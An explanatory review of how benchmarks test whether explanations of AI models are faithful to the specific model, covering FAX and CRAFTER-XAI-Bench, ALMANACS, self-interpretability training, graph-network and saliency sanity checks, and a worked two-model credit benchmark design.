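Suppose the explanation for an agent attacking zombies is that its health is high. The simulator could lower the agent's health and predict that it will move left, away from a zombie. If the agent escapes by moving up instead, the prediction counts as wrong, even though the explanation correctly implied that the agent would stop attacking.

In this test the simulator both chooses the probes and makes the predictions, so each explanation is tested on different probes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. If an explanation is that the agent's water supply doesn't affect its actions, the simulator might choose an easy probe in which the water level changes and the predicted action stays the same. An explanation of how the agent behaves at night with a skeleton nearby is much harder to turn into a prediction of one exact action. The second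 explanation could be just as accurate and more useful, but get a lower score.

Chen and colleagues also derived their follow-up questions from each explanation, but they reported generality alongside precision, so readers could see when an explanation had been tested only on a narrow range of questions. CRAFTER-XAI-Bench has a somewhat similar rating for informativeness, in which a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a user could apply the explanation to new states. But the model is instructed to ignore whether the explanation is correct, so the rating measures how general an explanation sounds rather than how widely its predictions hold.

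The simulator also has to write five hypotheses even when the explanation supports only one or two. It must then guess the rest, which lowers a vague explanation's score even if nothing in it is false.

### Checking claims by running the agent

Kim and colleagues use the benchmark to test their own method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX). The method is "agentic" in that a language model decides which explanation tools to use and then writes up the results. The tools include SHAP, a summary of the episode, a state editor and a search for counterfactuals, which are changes to the state that would change the game-playing agent's action.

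They call the state editor and the counterfactual search inherently faithful because both report what the agent did when run. If π is the agent's policy and s′ is an edited state, the claim "in state s′ the agent chooses action a" is true exactly when π(s′) = a. SHAP values involve further calculation and approximation, so a claim based on them may be false even when the language model reads them correctly.

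FAX works in four stages:

1. The language model plans which tools it needs and runs them.
2. It writes a draft answer.
3. It splits the draft into separate claims and tests them with the inherently faithful tools, using up to three tool calls per claim. For each test, it states in advance what the agent should do if the claim is true and what result would count against the claim.
4. It writes a final answer, keeping, qualifying or removing claims according to the results.

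A draft explanation might be that an agent is mining stone because it needs a stone pickaxe. Anyone who knows the game could have come up with that reason. FAX can test it by adding a stone pickaxe to the inventory and running the agent again. If the agent keeps mining, the explanation looks doubtful, but one test may not be conclusive because the agent could also be mining stone for a furnace.

In the paper's example of verification, the draft contained some claims inferred from SHAP values and others from the language model's general knowledge. FAX tested the claims by editing the state and left the unsupported ones out of its final answer. The language model can therefore still use general knowledge to propose claims about the agent, but FAX keeps only those that the agent's behaviour supports. Kim and colleagues warn that "verified" does not mean correct in every situation, because FAX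 tests only a few edits to one state.

### FAX scored much higher than the alternatives

The table gives the average faithfulness score with each of two simulators. Qwen3-32B is the main one, and Qwen3-8B is a smaller model from the same family.

| Method | Source of the explanation | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAX | Draft tested against the agent | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| ExplainerDashboard | Output of standard explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.17 |
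| Unstructured agentic XAI | Language model that uses tools without a fixed workflow | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| FAX without verification | Untested draft | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Tool-free explainer | Language model with no tools | 0.14 | 0.06 |

With five hypotheses for each of 41 scenarios, a run has 205 predictions. A score of 0.46 means about 94 were right, compared with 41 for the best baseline and 29 for the tool-free explainer.

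A user reading an untested draft would have had little reason to suspect from the writing that most predictions based on it would fail. Fluency was close to the maximum for all the language-model methods, at 0.97 for FAX and 0.99 for the version without verification, and those two had the same informativeness score, 0.90.

FAX remained first with the smaller simulator, but its score fell to 0.28 and its lead over the best baseline shrank from 26 points to 11. Kim and colleagues expected lower scores, because working out an agent's action in an edited state takes some reasoning. They describe the agreement between the two simulators as moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The ranking of FAX is therefore more reliable than the size of any score. Both simulators belong to the same family as the language model that wrote the explanations, and Kim and colleagues ran no human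 study. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far less from explanations than language models did, so the results may not carry over to people.

FAX revises its draft, and revision alone might have improved it. To check this, Kim and colleagues took the same FAX runs and replaced the verification stage with an instruction to reflect on the draft and consider what to keep, revise or remove, without letting the language model test anything. They scored all three versions in one evaluation run.

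| Version | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| FAX | 0.40 |
| Draft rewritten without testing claims | 0.18 |
| Unrevised draft | 0.18 |

FAX did better than the untested rewriting in 34 scenarios and worse in four, with three ties. The average difference was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28. Many scenarios share a state, so that interval may be too narrow if it treats them as independent, but such a consistent advantage is very unlikely to be luck. The untested rewriting had no detectable effect, helping in 15 scenarios and hurting in 16.

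The control shows that FAX benefited from the information it gained by running the agent, but not that testing claims is the best way to gain it. Verification gives the language model examples of the agent's actions in many more states, and the same number of randomly chosen edits might have been as useful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no control was given an equal number of queries to the agent. FAX also uses about 38,700 tokens per question in total, compared with 14,900 for the version without verification and 500 for the tool-free explainer.

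### What a low tool-free score means

The tool-free explainer scored 0.74 on the tables and 0.14 in Crafter. Part of the drop comes from Crafter having more possible answers. The tabular test has two, so guessing would score 0.5. Hafner's version of Crafter has 17 actions: doing nothing, moving in four directions, interacting with what is in front of the player, sleeping, and separate actions for placing each object and making each tool. Kim and colleagues do not state how many actions their agents have, but if the agents have all 17, guessing would score 1/17, or about 0.06.

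The difference is still large after adjusting for this. On the tables, the tool-free explainer covered 48% of the distance from random guessing to a perfect score. In Crafter it covered about 9%, and with the smaller simulator it did no better than random guessing.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because no agent chooses 17 actions equally often. A player spends much more time walking and collecting things than making iron swords. If the agents interacted with the object in front of them in 30% of the edited states, always predicting that action would score 0.30 without any explanation, which is higher than the simulator scored with explanations from any method except FAX.

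Kim and colleagues do not report the score for always predicting the most common action, or the score of a simulator with no explanation. Without the no-explanation score, readers cannot calculate a simulatability gain. Because the probes come from the explanations, measuring that score would take an extra step. The researchers could keep the edited states, hide the explanation and ask the simulator to predict again.

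These missing baselines matter because the low tool-free score has two possible causes. General knowledge of the game may be little help in predicting these particular agents, as the benchmark was designed to ensure, or the agents' exact actions may be hard to predict even for someone who understands them well.

There are several reasons to take the second possibility seriously. A correct description of a goal often leaves the next action open. If an agent is heading for a tree above it and to the left, it could move up or left first, and the simulator has to choose one. The benchmark includes questions about an agent's future plan, which may involve dozens of steps, but the score depends on a single action. The rules of the game also make the next action harder to predict. Hafner specifies that trying to make a tool without the right materials has no effect, so an agent can take pointless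 actions with little penalty.

Trained agents may also play badly. In Hafner's original tests, the best agent scored 10.0% on his scale after a million steps of training, while human experts scored 50.5%. The three agents in CRAFTER-XAI-Bench had different rewards and may be more or less skilled. Knowing how to play well is little help in predicting what a weak player will do, for the same reason that a good guesser agrees less often with an inaccurate classifier. If the agents are weak, the tool-free explainer would score low because they make mistakes, not because they have unusual goals.

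The simulator's limitations may also contribute. Kim and colleagues list three sources of error in the scoring: edited states that are too difficult to reason about, edits that are invalid or incomplete, and a simulator that relies on its own prior. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) found that language models could model the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents "to some extent only", and that their understanding of how states change could decline as tasks became more complex. That study used models such as GPT-3.5, which are much weaker than current ones, so the evidence is only modest.

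FAX's higher score is evidence against the most extreme version of this view, because the same simulator made far more correct predictions when its explanations included information about the agents. Separate results for each agent would provide further evidence. A language model that knows Minecraft could work out most of the steps to a diamond from the rules alone, but a pacifist departs from normal play. If the score depends mainly on general knowledge, the tool-free explainer should do better on the Diamond Seeker than on the Pacifist. If it does equally badly on both, unpredictable actions are the more likely cause.

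### The method and the metric use the same edits

FAX's verification stage and the benchmark's scoring are almost the same procedure. In both, a language model takes a claim from an explanation, edits the state to test it, predicts an action and runs the agent. Both use the same state-editing tool. FAX therefore tests its explanations in much the same way as the benchmark later scores them, while the methods it is compared with have no such stage.

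Some overlap is reasonable, because running the agent is a sensible way to check a claim about its behaviour, whether to improve an explanation or to score it. The more serious problem is that a final explanation can include the result of a test, such as "with a stone pickaxe in its inventory, the agent moves left". Kim and colleagues' definition of a faithful explanation explicitly allows such statements. The simulator looks for claims it can test with an edit, so it may well choose the same edit and predict the result given in the explanation. If the agent always responds to the same state in the same way, the prediction will be correct.

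Kim and colleagues gave copied edits less weight in the tabular test but describe no similar adjustment for Crafter. A simple calculation shows how much copying could matter. Let x be the share of FAX's probes that copy an edit from the explanation, and assume that predictions on copied edits are always right. Assume also that FAX's other predictions are only as good as those from the unrevised draft, which scored 0.18 in the control experiment. FAX's score would then be

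x + 0.18(1 − x)

Reaching the 0.40 that FAX scored in that experiment would require an x of about 0.27. The same calculation for the main results, where FAX scored 0.46 and the version without verification 0.17, gives about 0.35. Copying could therefore account for FAX's entire advantage if about 27% to 35% of probes repeated an edit from the explanation. That is a worst case, and the true share may be much smaller. Other researchers could measure it, because Kim and colleagues have released the explanations, scores, evaluation code and trained agents.

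Even if copying test results turned out to be common, a high score would still be evidence that an explainer had consulted the agent, because the tool-free explainer had no results to copy. But users mostly want to predict what an agent will do in untested situations, and a list of past test results may not help them much.

### Would the explanation fit another agent?

An explanation can be based entirely on tests of one agent and still describe all three. "It attacks a zombie that is standing next to it" might be a well-supported claim about the Diamond Seeker, but it could be equally true of the Item Hoarder. The claim would earn full credit because the benchmark compares each explanation only with the agent it is about.

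With three agents available, each agent's explanations could also be scored on how well they predict the other two. Suppose FAX's explanations of the Diamond Seeker scored 0.46 on the Diamond Seeker and 0.40 on the Item Hoarder. Most of their predictive value would then come from facts about how both agents play. If they scored only 0.15 on the Item Hoarder, most of it would be specific to the Diamond Seeker. Kim and colleagues report no such comparison. In one selected example, FAX does write different explanations for two agents that take the same action, but explanations can differ without each being better at predicting its own agent.

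When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between families of language models, about 90% of the gain remained. The Crafter agents may have less in common than those models do, since they were trained to pursue different goals, but they all act in the same environment and must eat, drink and avoid being killed.

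## What other tests make the right explanation hard to guess?

Someone who knows how to play Crafter can say something true about all three agents without examining them. Researchers have tried to make explanations harder to guess by asking a model questions that have no correct answer, giving it an arbitrary rule to follow, or altering the model and checking whether its explanations change.

### Questions without a correct answer

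*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an explainer that writes calculus lessons. If a language model usually answers calculus questions correctly, the lessons could help a simulator predict its answers, even though they contain no information about the model. The benchmark therefore uses yes-or-no questions without objective answers, on twelve topics including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and AI systems that seek power.

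The questions come from templates, 15 for each topic. Each template describes an unusual situation and has five blanks, with 15 possible phrases for each blank. Each template produces 500 training questions and 50 test questions. The training questions use only some of the phrases, so the test questions contain new combinations and phrases that don't appear in training. This makes it harder for the simulator to do well by copying the answer to a nearly identical question.

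The target models were flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl, with 3 billion parameters, and vicuna-7b-v1.3, with 7 billion. Both are small models from 2023, so the results say little about current ones. The simulator was GPT-4. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar training questions and the target model's probability of answering yes to each. It either saw nothing else or saw one of four kinds of explanation for those ten answers:

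- A counterfactual is a similar question on which the model's probability of yes differed by more than 0.2.
- A rationalization is the model's own step-by-step reasoning for its answer.
- An attention explanation lists the 25 words or word fragments with the most weight in the model's final attention layer.
- An Integrated Gradients explanation lists the 25 that contributed most according to a method that tracks the output while scaling the input up from a neutral baseline.

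GPT-4 never saw an explanation of the test question itself, so no explanation could leak the answer. Mills and colleagues scored its predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p))

Here y is the target model's probability of yes and p is the simulator's prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0. If y is 0.8 and p is 0.6, the divergence is about 0.09.

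| Prediction method | Average divergence, flan-alpaca | Average divergence, vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with rationalizations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

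No kind of explanation reliably improved the predictions. The most notable success was on sycophancy, where counterfactuals lowered the divergence for flan-alpaca from 0.19 to 0.15. Vicuna's rationalizations raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27 on situational awareness, and that topic accounts for most of their poor average.

To check whether GPT-4 was simply bad at using explanations, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a formula that gave each of the five phrases a number, multiplied the numbers by random weights and turned the total into a probability. GPT-4's divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of the formula and 0.16 with the actual weights, so it could use a good explanation, at least of a simple rule. Ten human labellers answered questions from five of the topics and also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations,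 though rationalizations did help them with hiring decisions.

The control condition was also unusually strong. It included ten of the model's answers to similar questions, which already contain a lot of information about the model, so an explanation had to add information beyond them. In Mayne and colleagues' study, where explanations did help, the simulator had seen only one earlier answer.

### Shared habits can replace the correct answer

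Most people would probably give the same answer to many questions about hiring or power-seeking, even when there is no correct answer, and language models trained on similar text may lean the same way. If two models each say yes to 80% of questions and their answers are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Comparing GPT-4 with the average training answer shows how much a general tendency to say yes could explain, but not whether GPT-4 and the target model have similar ideas about when to say yes.

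Without explanations, GPT-4 predicted both language models better than the average training answer did, but it predicted the linear formula worse, with a divergence of 0.54 against 0.41. Mills and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is better at learning another language model's behaviour from examples than at learning a linear formula. This may be because GPT-4 would have answered many of the questions the same way itself. But the formula's answers may also have varied in ways that could not be inferred from ten examples. Asking GPT-4 to predict the language models' answers without any examples would help to separate these possibilities.

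The two models also appear to behave differently. Hiring decisions were the easiest topic to predict for flan-alpaca and the second hardest for vicuna, though this may be partly because each model had its own set of questions. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded in much the same way to one of Mayne and colleagues' self-driving car dilemmas, which, like the hiring questions, had no correct answer.

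### Preferences chosen at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, removed the expected answer by using random numbers. They invented 100 shopping and decision problems, each with its own character. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a weight between −100 and +100. The character preferred whichever option had the higher total:

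total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

The w terms are the weights and the a terms are the option's attributes, converted to a common scale. A Macbeth with a weight of −60 for ceiling height would count high ceilings heavily against an option. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training data did not include the weights.

They then had each model make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their choices, the researchers asked the models ten times for each character how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged the replies.

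| Model giving the weights | Correlation with learned weights, GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

No one could guess the intended weights from common sense, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training had not worked perfectly, so the models might have kept some of their original preferences and could have guessed those, but the first row of the table rules this out as a major factor. Like a tool-free explainer, the original models knew what the decision was about but not how the trained model made it, and their answers were almost useless. On Kim and colleagues' familiar tables, by contrast, a tool-free explainer got the highest score.

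For the last row, the researchers trained each model to report the intended weights of 50 characters, tested it on the other 50, and then swapped the two groups. Even after this training, the reported weights accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the learned weights (0.74² ≈ 0.55).

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without the model examining how it decides. This matters less for a test of model-specific faithfulness, because the reports match the trained model's behaviour either way. A bigger limitation is that the models only had to fill in five numbers for attributes the researchers had already named, whereas most explanations must also identify the relevant factors.

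### The rule in the data may not be the rule in the model

Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports with what the models had learned. In other benchmarks, the designers assume that training worked. They create artificial data whose labels follow a known rule, train a model until it is accurate, and score an explainer by whether it finds the rule. But an accurate model may have learned a different rule that gives the same labels.

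Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained neural networks to classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. In one dataset, every graph contained either a ring of five points or a "house", which is a five-point ring with an extra line across it. The intended rule was to look for the house. But the extra line gave every house graph an average of 2.08 lines per point, while every ring graph averaged exactly 2. A network could classify all the graphs correctly by this average without recognizing a house.

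The researchers trained one recursive network, called GESN, and two convolutional ones, called GIN and GC. All three got every training and test case right. They then used explanation methods to score the points in each graph by importance, and measured how well the scores picked out the points that the intended rule depends on. They repeated this for the rule based on averages, which depends on the points with many connections. The table gives the AUROC for a method called CAM on the three datasets where both rules work. Random scores would get about 0.5.

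| Shapes in the graphs | GESN: shape rule | GESN: average rule | GIN: shape rule | GIN: average rule | GC: shape rule | GC: average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid or nothing | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| House or ring | 0.769 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| Grid and house, or only one | 0.696 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.953 | 0.900 |

GESN's explanations looked mediocre when judged by the intended rule and perfect when judged by the other rule. A benchmark that checked only for the intended rule would have given CAM a lower score for describing GESN correctly. It might also have rewarded an explainer that guessed the intended rule from the dataset's design.

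The evidence is somewhat circular, since the researchers used explanations to work out what the networks had learned and then judged the explanations against that. The evidence is also less clear for the convolutional networks. GC's explanations fit the average rule better on the house data, and Integrated Gradients, another of the methods, favoured the average rule for several networks where CAM did not. A more direct test would be to add a line elsewhere in a ring graph, which would raise the average without creating a house. A network that used the average should then change its answer.

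*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that the planted rule is the wrong standard for any network that does not rely on it. It also notes that trivial methods, such as picking a point or line in the graph at random, can recover the expected answer on some existing datasets. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) had already given the first warning in the title of their paper on graph networks, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Some graph networks produce an explanation along with each prediction, but according to *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, many of these can classify as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they classify, and most faithfulness metrics can miss this.

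### Networks built by hand

One way to be sure of a model's rule is to set its weights by hand instead of training it. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this in *XAI-Units* to test methods that give each input feature an importance score. They compare their benchmark to programmers' unit tests, each of which checks one small piece of behaviour. Most of the networks for tabular data come with a known correct explanation, and the usual score is the squared difference between that explanation and the method's.

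In one test, one feature cancels another's effect. The researchers compare this to a patient's normal temperature, which is usually reassuring but means little if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In another test, the weight of one feature depends on the value of a second, as when salary matters more to a credit score for younger customers than for older ones.

A third test includes features that have no effect on the prediction, although the network does process them. The network calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes whose scores are u and v, the probability of the first is

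eᵘ / (eᵘ + eᵛ)

An irrelevant feature adds the same amount, k, to both scores, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both multiplied by eᵏ, which cancels out. A good method should therefore give the feature no importance, and the benchmark penalizes any method that gives it much importance.

Lee and colleagues built the networks directly because, given the Rashomon effect, a trained network might not have learned the intended rule. The benchmark also includes trained versions for comparison.

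Knowing every weight in a model isn't always enough to determine the correct explanation. The benchmark has no correct importance scores for two of the tabular tests, one of which is on arbitrary logical formulas, and uses general measures of quality instead. The dispute over SHAP was similar, since the two calculations give different results even for the bank's history model, whose rule is completely known.

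### Changing the model

Even when nobody knows the right explanation, a researcher can change the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image, can produce something very similar to a saliency map without using any classifier, so it is the visual counterpart of a tool-free explainer.

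In their parameter randomization test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. This destroyed what the network had learned, and they compared the saliency maps before and after. In their label randomization test, they trained one network on correctly labelled images and another on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network memorized the shuffled labels, with over 95% training accuracy, but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared the two networks' saliency maps for the same test images.

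They tried several methods on networks trained to recognize photographs, handwritten digits and clothing. The simplest, the gradient, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation modifies this calculation by discarding negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broader regions.

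| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Map changes but still highlights plausible parts of the image |
| Integrated Gradients | Map looks similar, but positive and negative values change | Same pattern |

Guided backpropagation often produces the most attractive maps, but in these tests it was hardly more informative about the network's weights than an edge detector. Integrated Gradients maps looked similar before and after randomization because the method roughly multiplies the gradient by the image. A black background with a value of zero therefore stays at zero whatever the network has learned, and the outline of the digit remains visible.

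Adebayo and colleagues point out that even an untrained network reflects its designers' choices about how to process images. An explanation that ignores the learned weights may therefore contain some information about the architecture, but it would not help anyone find out what this particular network had learned.

The same test would quickly expose a tool-free explainer of loan classifiers. The explainer would give the same account of a trained classifier and a randomized one, because it examines neither. The test would have to compare the meanings of the two explanations, since a language model may word the same explanation differently each time. A less drastic change, such as retraining a classifier without one feature, would leave a model that still works but differs in a known way.

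However, passing the test proves little. A program that drew a random map every time would pass, because its maps would always change. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present the tests as a way to reject methods before relying on one in practice.

### The result can depend on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing the test can also be misleading. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A good map for a trained network should highlight it, and a map for an untrained network might do so too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were sensitive to the model.

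They designed tasks in which the trained network should look somewhere else. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, each with 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the maps from both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the maps of untrained networks.

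The pictures with two objects are a better test of model-specific faithfulness than the original test, because they allow two competent networks to be compared on the same image. An explainer based only on what usually matters in such pictures could not distinguish between the two networks. However, the evidence is mostly example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye.

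The choice of task also can't fully explain the original results. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation were tested on the same images and the same randomized networks, but only the gradient maps changed. Gradient maps tend to be noisier, so they may have changed partly because the noise did. Even so, a user with an ordinary photograph could not tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both passed once the task was suitable.

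Later work has questioned and adapted the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, describes a version that averages the results over several noisy copies of the input to make them more stable. In 2024, Hedström and colleagues proposed a faster version that measures how complicated the explanations are instead of how similar. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula:

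score = (complexity for random network − complexity for trained network) / complexity for trained network

*REPEAT* (2024) explains the idea behind the test, which is that an explanation should be more scattered for a random network than for a trained one. If the explanation's complexity is 6 for the random network and 5 for the trained one, the score is 0.2. This makes the test take less computation, but a focused explanation can still highlight the wrong features.

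### From artificial models to ordinary ones

Failure on a simple artificial model is usually more informative than success. If a method gives the wrong importance scores for a small network whose weights are all known, there is little reason to trust it on a large one. Lee and colleagues' tests also led them to a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one method. Success shows only that a method can handle the kind of rule tested in isolation, whereas an ordinary trained model may combine many rules, and its features may be correlated.

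In ALMANACS, GPT-4 made much better predictions about a synthetic formula when given a true description of it, but none of the four explanation methods reliably helped it predict real language models. The first result shows that GPT-4 could use a good explanation of a simple rule, but not that any available method could produce a good explanation of a complicated rule.

Plunkett and colleagues tested more directly whether the results extend to ordinary behaviour. They had the models choose for 100 new characters without training on those characters' preferences, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what someone like Jean Valjean would want. Training the models to report the random weights also helped them report more accurately the weights they used for these new characters. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

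This is encouraging, but the natural weights are no longer arbitrary. A model could report that Jean Valjean prefers a cheaper cereal because that is a reasonable guess, and it could choose the cheaper cereal for him for the same reason. Before the reporting practice, the models were no better at describing natural weights than random ones, so common sense gave them no obvious advantage, but the practice may have taught them to turn common sense into better numbers. Comparing each model's reports with the other model's weights would show how much of the improvement was specific to the model. Plunkett and colleagues also did not test whether the practice helps models explain anything other than choices between options with listed attributes.

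## How should an explanation benchmark be built to keep them apart?

A benchmark for an ordinary task such as lending needs at least two target models that are equally good at the task but follow different rules. An explanation of the task should then fit both about equally well, while an explanation of one model should fit that model better.

### A worked example with two credit models

Building such a benchmark takes five steps:

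1. Train two classifiers on the same loan records, leaving a different important feature out of each. One might never see applicants' incomes, and the other might never see their past defaults. Check that the two have similar task accuracy.
2. Run both classifiers on new applicants and separate the cases on which they agree from those on which they disagree. If there are hardly any disagreements, the classifiers are probably getting the missing information from correlated features, and the designer needs a different pair.
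3. Choose a fixed set of probes before anyone writes an explanation.
4. Have each explainer explain both models.
5. Give each explanation to a simulator, and compare its predictions with the outputs of both models.

Suppose there are 200 probes, and the models agree on 140 and disagree on 60. These numbers and the accuracies that follow are invented for illustration. An explanation of the task alone gives a simulation accuracy of 0.9 on the agreement probes and 0.5 on the disagreement probes. A model-specific explanation gives 0.9 and 0.8. Over all the probes, the accuracies for the model being explained are

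task explanation: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

model-specific explanation: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87

With only two possible outputs, a prediction that is wrong about one model on a disagreement probe must be right about the other. The model-specific explanation therefore matches the other model on only 20% of these probes.

| Explanation | Agreement probes | Disagreement probes | All probes, own model | All probes, other model | Own minus other |
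|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Model-specific | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The task explanation scores 0.5 because the two models are equally accurate. Exactly one model is right on each of the 60 disagreement probes, so each is right on 30, and a simulator that always gave the correct label would match each model half the time. If one model were five points more accurate over the 200 probes, it would be right on 35 of the 60, and the same simulator would match it 58% of the time.

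An explainer's prior may also favour one model's rule. An explainer that always cites low income will score well on a model that uses income and badly on one that uses credit history. Averaging its scores over the two models removes this advantage. If the explainer writes the same thing about both models, the simulator makes the same predictions for both. Its prediction on each disagreement probe is then right for one model and wrong for the other, so the average is exactly 0.5 whatever the explanation claims.

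### Reporting the disagreement probes separately

Over all 200 probes, the model-specific explanation leads to 174 correct predictions and the task explanation to 156. The difference of 18 comes entirely from the 60 disagreement probes, where the scores are 48 and 30. The other 140 probes add random variation but don't help identify which model an explanation describes.

The standard error measures how much a difference would typically vary by chance. For two independent samples of n probes with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is

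SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

On the disagreement probes, the difference is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.083, or about 3.6 standard errors. Over all the probes, the difference is 0.09 with a standard error of 0.038, or about 2.4 standard errors. In practice, both explanations would usually be tested on the same probes, so a paired test that compares them probe by probe would be more suitable.

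Detecting a smaller effect takes many more probes. If the model-specific explanation were only 60% accurate on the disagreement probes, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 196 of them. At the same rate of disagreement, the benchmark would need about 650 probes in total.

Disagreements can be hard to find when models are very accurate. When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so two models that each have accuracy a can disagree on at most 2(1 − a) of cases. At 85% accuracy the limit is 30%, which is the rate in the example. At 99% it is 2%, and finding 60 disagreements would take at least 3,000 applicants.

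The applicants on whom models disagree may also be unusual, such as people with high incomes and past defaults. A loan officer who mostly handles ordinary applications would learn more from the score over all the probes, provided the probes reflect the usual mix of applicants. Some disagreements are also nearly arbitrary. If one model estimates the risk of default at 49% and the other at 51%, their outputs may differ even though their rules are almost the same. Requiring a minimum gap between the two estimates would exclude these cases but leave fewer probes.

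The test also depends on which second model is chosen. An explanation that distinguishes the history model from the income model might still fit a third model that uses both credit history and loan amount, so adding more comparison models makes the test stricter.

Poché and colleagues recommend a related method, over-sampling the target model's errors. This needs only one model, but it has the same drawbacks as balancing by correctness. Disagreement probes need no labels and leave out any mistake that the two models share. If the two models are equally accurate, the probes are also automatically balanced by correctness.

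### What each control can show

A two-model design still needs controls, because a difference between scores can have several causes.

| Control | What it rules out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Credit for what the simulator could already predict | Task knowledge that the explanation adds |
| Tool-free explainer | Treating a score as proof of access when general knowledge can match it | Whether a low tool-free score is due to unusual rules or to outputs that are hard to predict |
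| Swapped explanation | Credit for information that predicts another model equally well | Whether the surviving gain is general help or a rule both models follow |
| Placebo text | Effects of simply having more text to read | Useful general information that a relevant explanation would add |
| Balancing by correctness | Credit for simply giving correct labels | Mistakes that the simulator and target model share |
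| Retrained model | Explanations that stay the same when the model changes | Other effects of retraining, and priors that happen to suit the new model |

A tool-free explainer should receive everything the other explainers do except access to the target model. In the tabular test by Kim and colleagues, the tool-free explainer had the highest score even though it did not receive the dataset description that most of the other methods got. A comparison with equal information would be easier to interpret.

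Kim and colleagues also used the retrained-model control. For each of the three datasets, they removed the classifier's most important feature and trained a new classifier of the same type on the remaining features. They chose features that people would also expect to matter, so a language model's prior would still point to a feature that the new classifier could not use. The table gives the faithfulness scores of the tool-free explainer and of FAX, which tests its claims by querying the classifier.

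| Dataset | Feature removed | Tool-free, original | Tool-free, retrained | FAX, original | FAX, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Glucose | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | Number of prior crimes | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| German Credit | Loan amount | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

FAX's scores hardly changed. The tool-free explainer's score fell sharply on COMPAS and somewhat on German Credit, but rose on diabetes. Its average fell from 0.74, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The text gives a new average of 0.68, the tables give 0.60, and the three scores above average 0.63. COMPAS accounts for most of the drop in every version, so the result depends largely on one dataset.

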